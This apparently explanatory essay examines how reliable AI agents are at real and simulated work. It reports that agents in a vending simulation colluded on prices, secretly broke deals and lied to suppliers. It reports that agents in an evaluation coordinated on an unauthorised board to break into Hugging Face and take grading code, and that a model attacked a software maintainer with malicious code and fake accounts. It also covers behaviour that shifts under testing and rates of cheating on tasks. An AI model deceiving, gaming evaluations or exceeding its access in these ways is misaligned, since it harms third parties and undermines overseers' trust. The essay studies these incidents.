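METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of general capability.

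In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which Naam put at roughly 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's, which Naam put at roughly 9 minutes.

One objection to such comparisons is that some real requests are impossible. If more than a fifth of the jobs of every length couldn't be done, even a perfect agent would have no 80 per cent horizon. People at work also leave out information they assume everyone knows. Short horizons in real use give the port's owners good reason to check the system's work, but they may reflect unclear requests as much as unsteady agents.

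### A year of running a vending machine

The company Andon Labs tests for drift more directly. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent runs a small vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, and the simulation tests whether the agent can keep doing them.

Agents in the first edition, from 2025, sometimes did better than humans, but The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts* also describes how an agent sometimes "spirals into conspiracy theories". Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than its starting $500. Runs went wrong when a model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or got into a loop of increasingly agitated messages, from which it rarely recovered. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns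 and when the model's working memory filled up.

The same model, with the same instructions, ran a profitable business in one simulation and abandoned it in another. This is much closer to the hot mess that Sohl-Dickstein describes than anything in the time-horizon data. The failure could start with a very small error, such as wrongly believing that stock had arrived. The agent would then send someone to load a machine with goods that weren't there, and look for an explanation. It ended up far off course because nothing corrected the first error in time.

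The second edition, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder and simulates a full year with delays and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. A model's score is its average over five runs, which makes ranking easy but can hide a bankruptcy in one of them. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three newer models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco, where they could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). We can't compare this directly with the $63,000 because the three machines shared customers.

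The models' faults had also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made price agreements while secretly undercutting them, broke 11 in all, and lied to suppliers. These broken promises brought in customers, and the conduct served a single aim, profit. An agent losing track of its business might instead break a promise by accident.

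That aim was hardly arbitrary, since the models' developers had trained them to complete tasks and the task was to run a business profitably. The competition is evidence that recent agents can pursue an assigned goal for a simulated year, and that they may use means nobody asked for. It doesn't show what an agent would do with a goal chosen at random, or how these models would behave without a task.

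### Two incidents from July 2026

Agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. We hear about these cases because something went badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents misbehave. They can still help show whether the misbehavior was a one-off and whether it served a goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the following month. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

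The conduct of the 700 agents may have been closer to a single decision that spread than to 700 independent repetitions, because the agents were reading one another's messages. About 500 agents used the board and didn't join in. Finding out how repeatable the conduct was would require running the whole group again from the start.

The agents' aim is easier to identify, at least in part. Many of them worked towards the same piece of information, which erratic agents would be unlikely to do. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents went on to obtain private grading code from the company's own research computers. However, knowing how it will be scored would help an agent that wants a high score, one that wants to please its developers, and one that has something to hide. We can therefore infer more about the means the agents pursued than about their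 final goals, as the instrumental convergence thesis would lead us to expect. Of these goals, a high score seems the most likely, because training rewards models for scoring well.

The second incident took place during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use.

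This case is more informative because the institute replayed it and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked again in replays, so the original attack was not a one-off. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Yet the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

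If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, the extra information should have changed what it did, provided the model believed it. The replays suggest instead that the model kept working on its assigned task and that its stated view of harm had little influence on its actions.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replays can't show whether the models had become better behaved or behaved well because they thought they were being tested.

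### How often do agents cheat?

An incident is a case that somebody noticed, whereas a test with a fixed set of scenarios also counts the runs in which nothing happens. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
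| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating lets an agent appear to have succeeded when it hasn't, or succeed with less work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models that led Epoch's index, cheated least. They should have cheated most if very capable agents were bound to pursue apparent success by any means. The cheating rates of Google's two models differed almost eightfold. How a developer trains a particular model seems to matter a great deal, and an outsider who knew only that an agent was capable could not have predicted how often it would cheat.

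We can't tell from the rates whether a model cheats consistently in the same scenarios. We would see a rate close to Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1 per cent if it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, but also if it cheated in about one run in 25 whatever the scenario. In the first case, the port's owners could find out which kind of job leads to cheating and stop giving it to the system. In the second, a system that took on fifty such jobs would have an 88 per cent chance of cheating at least once, and the owners would have to check every job.
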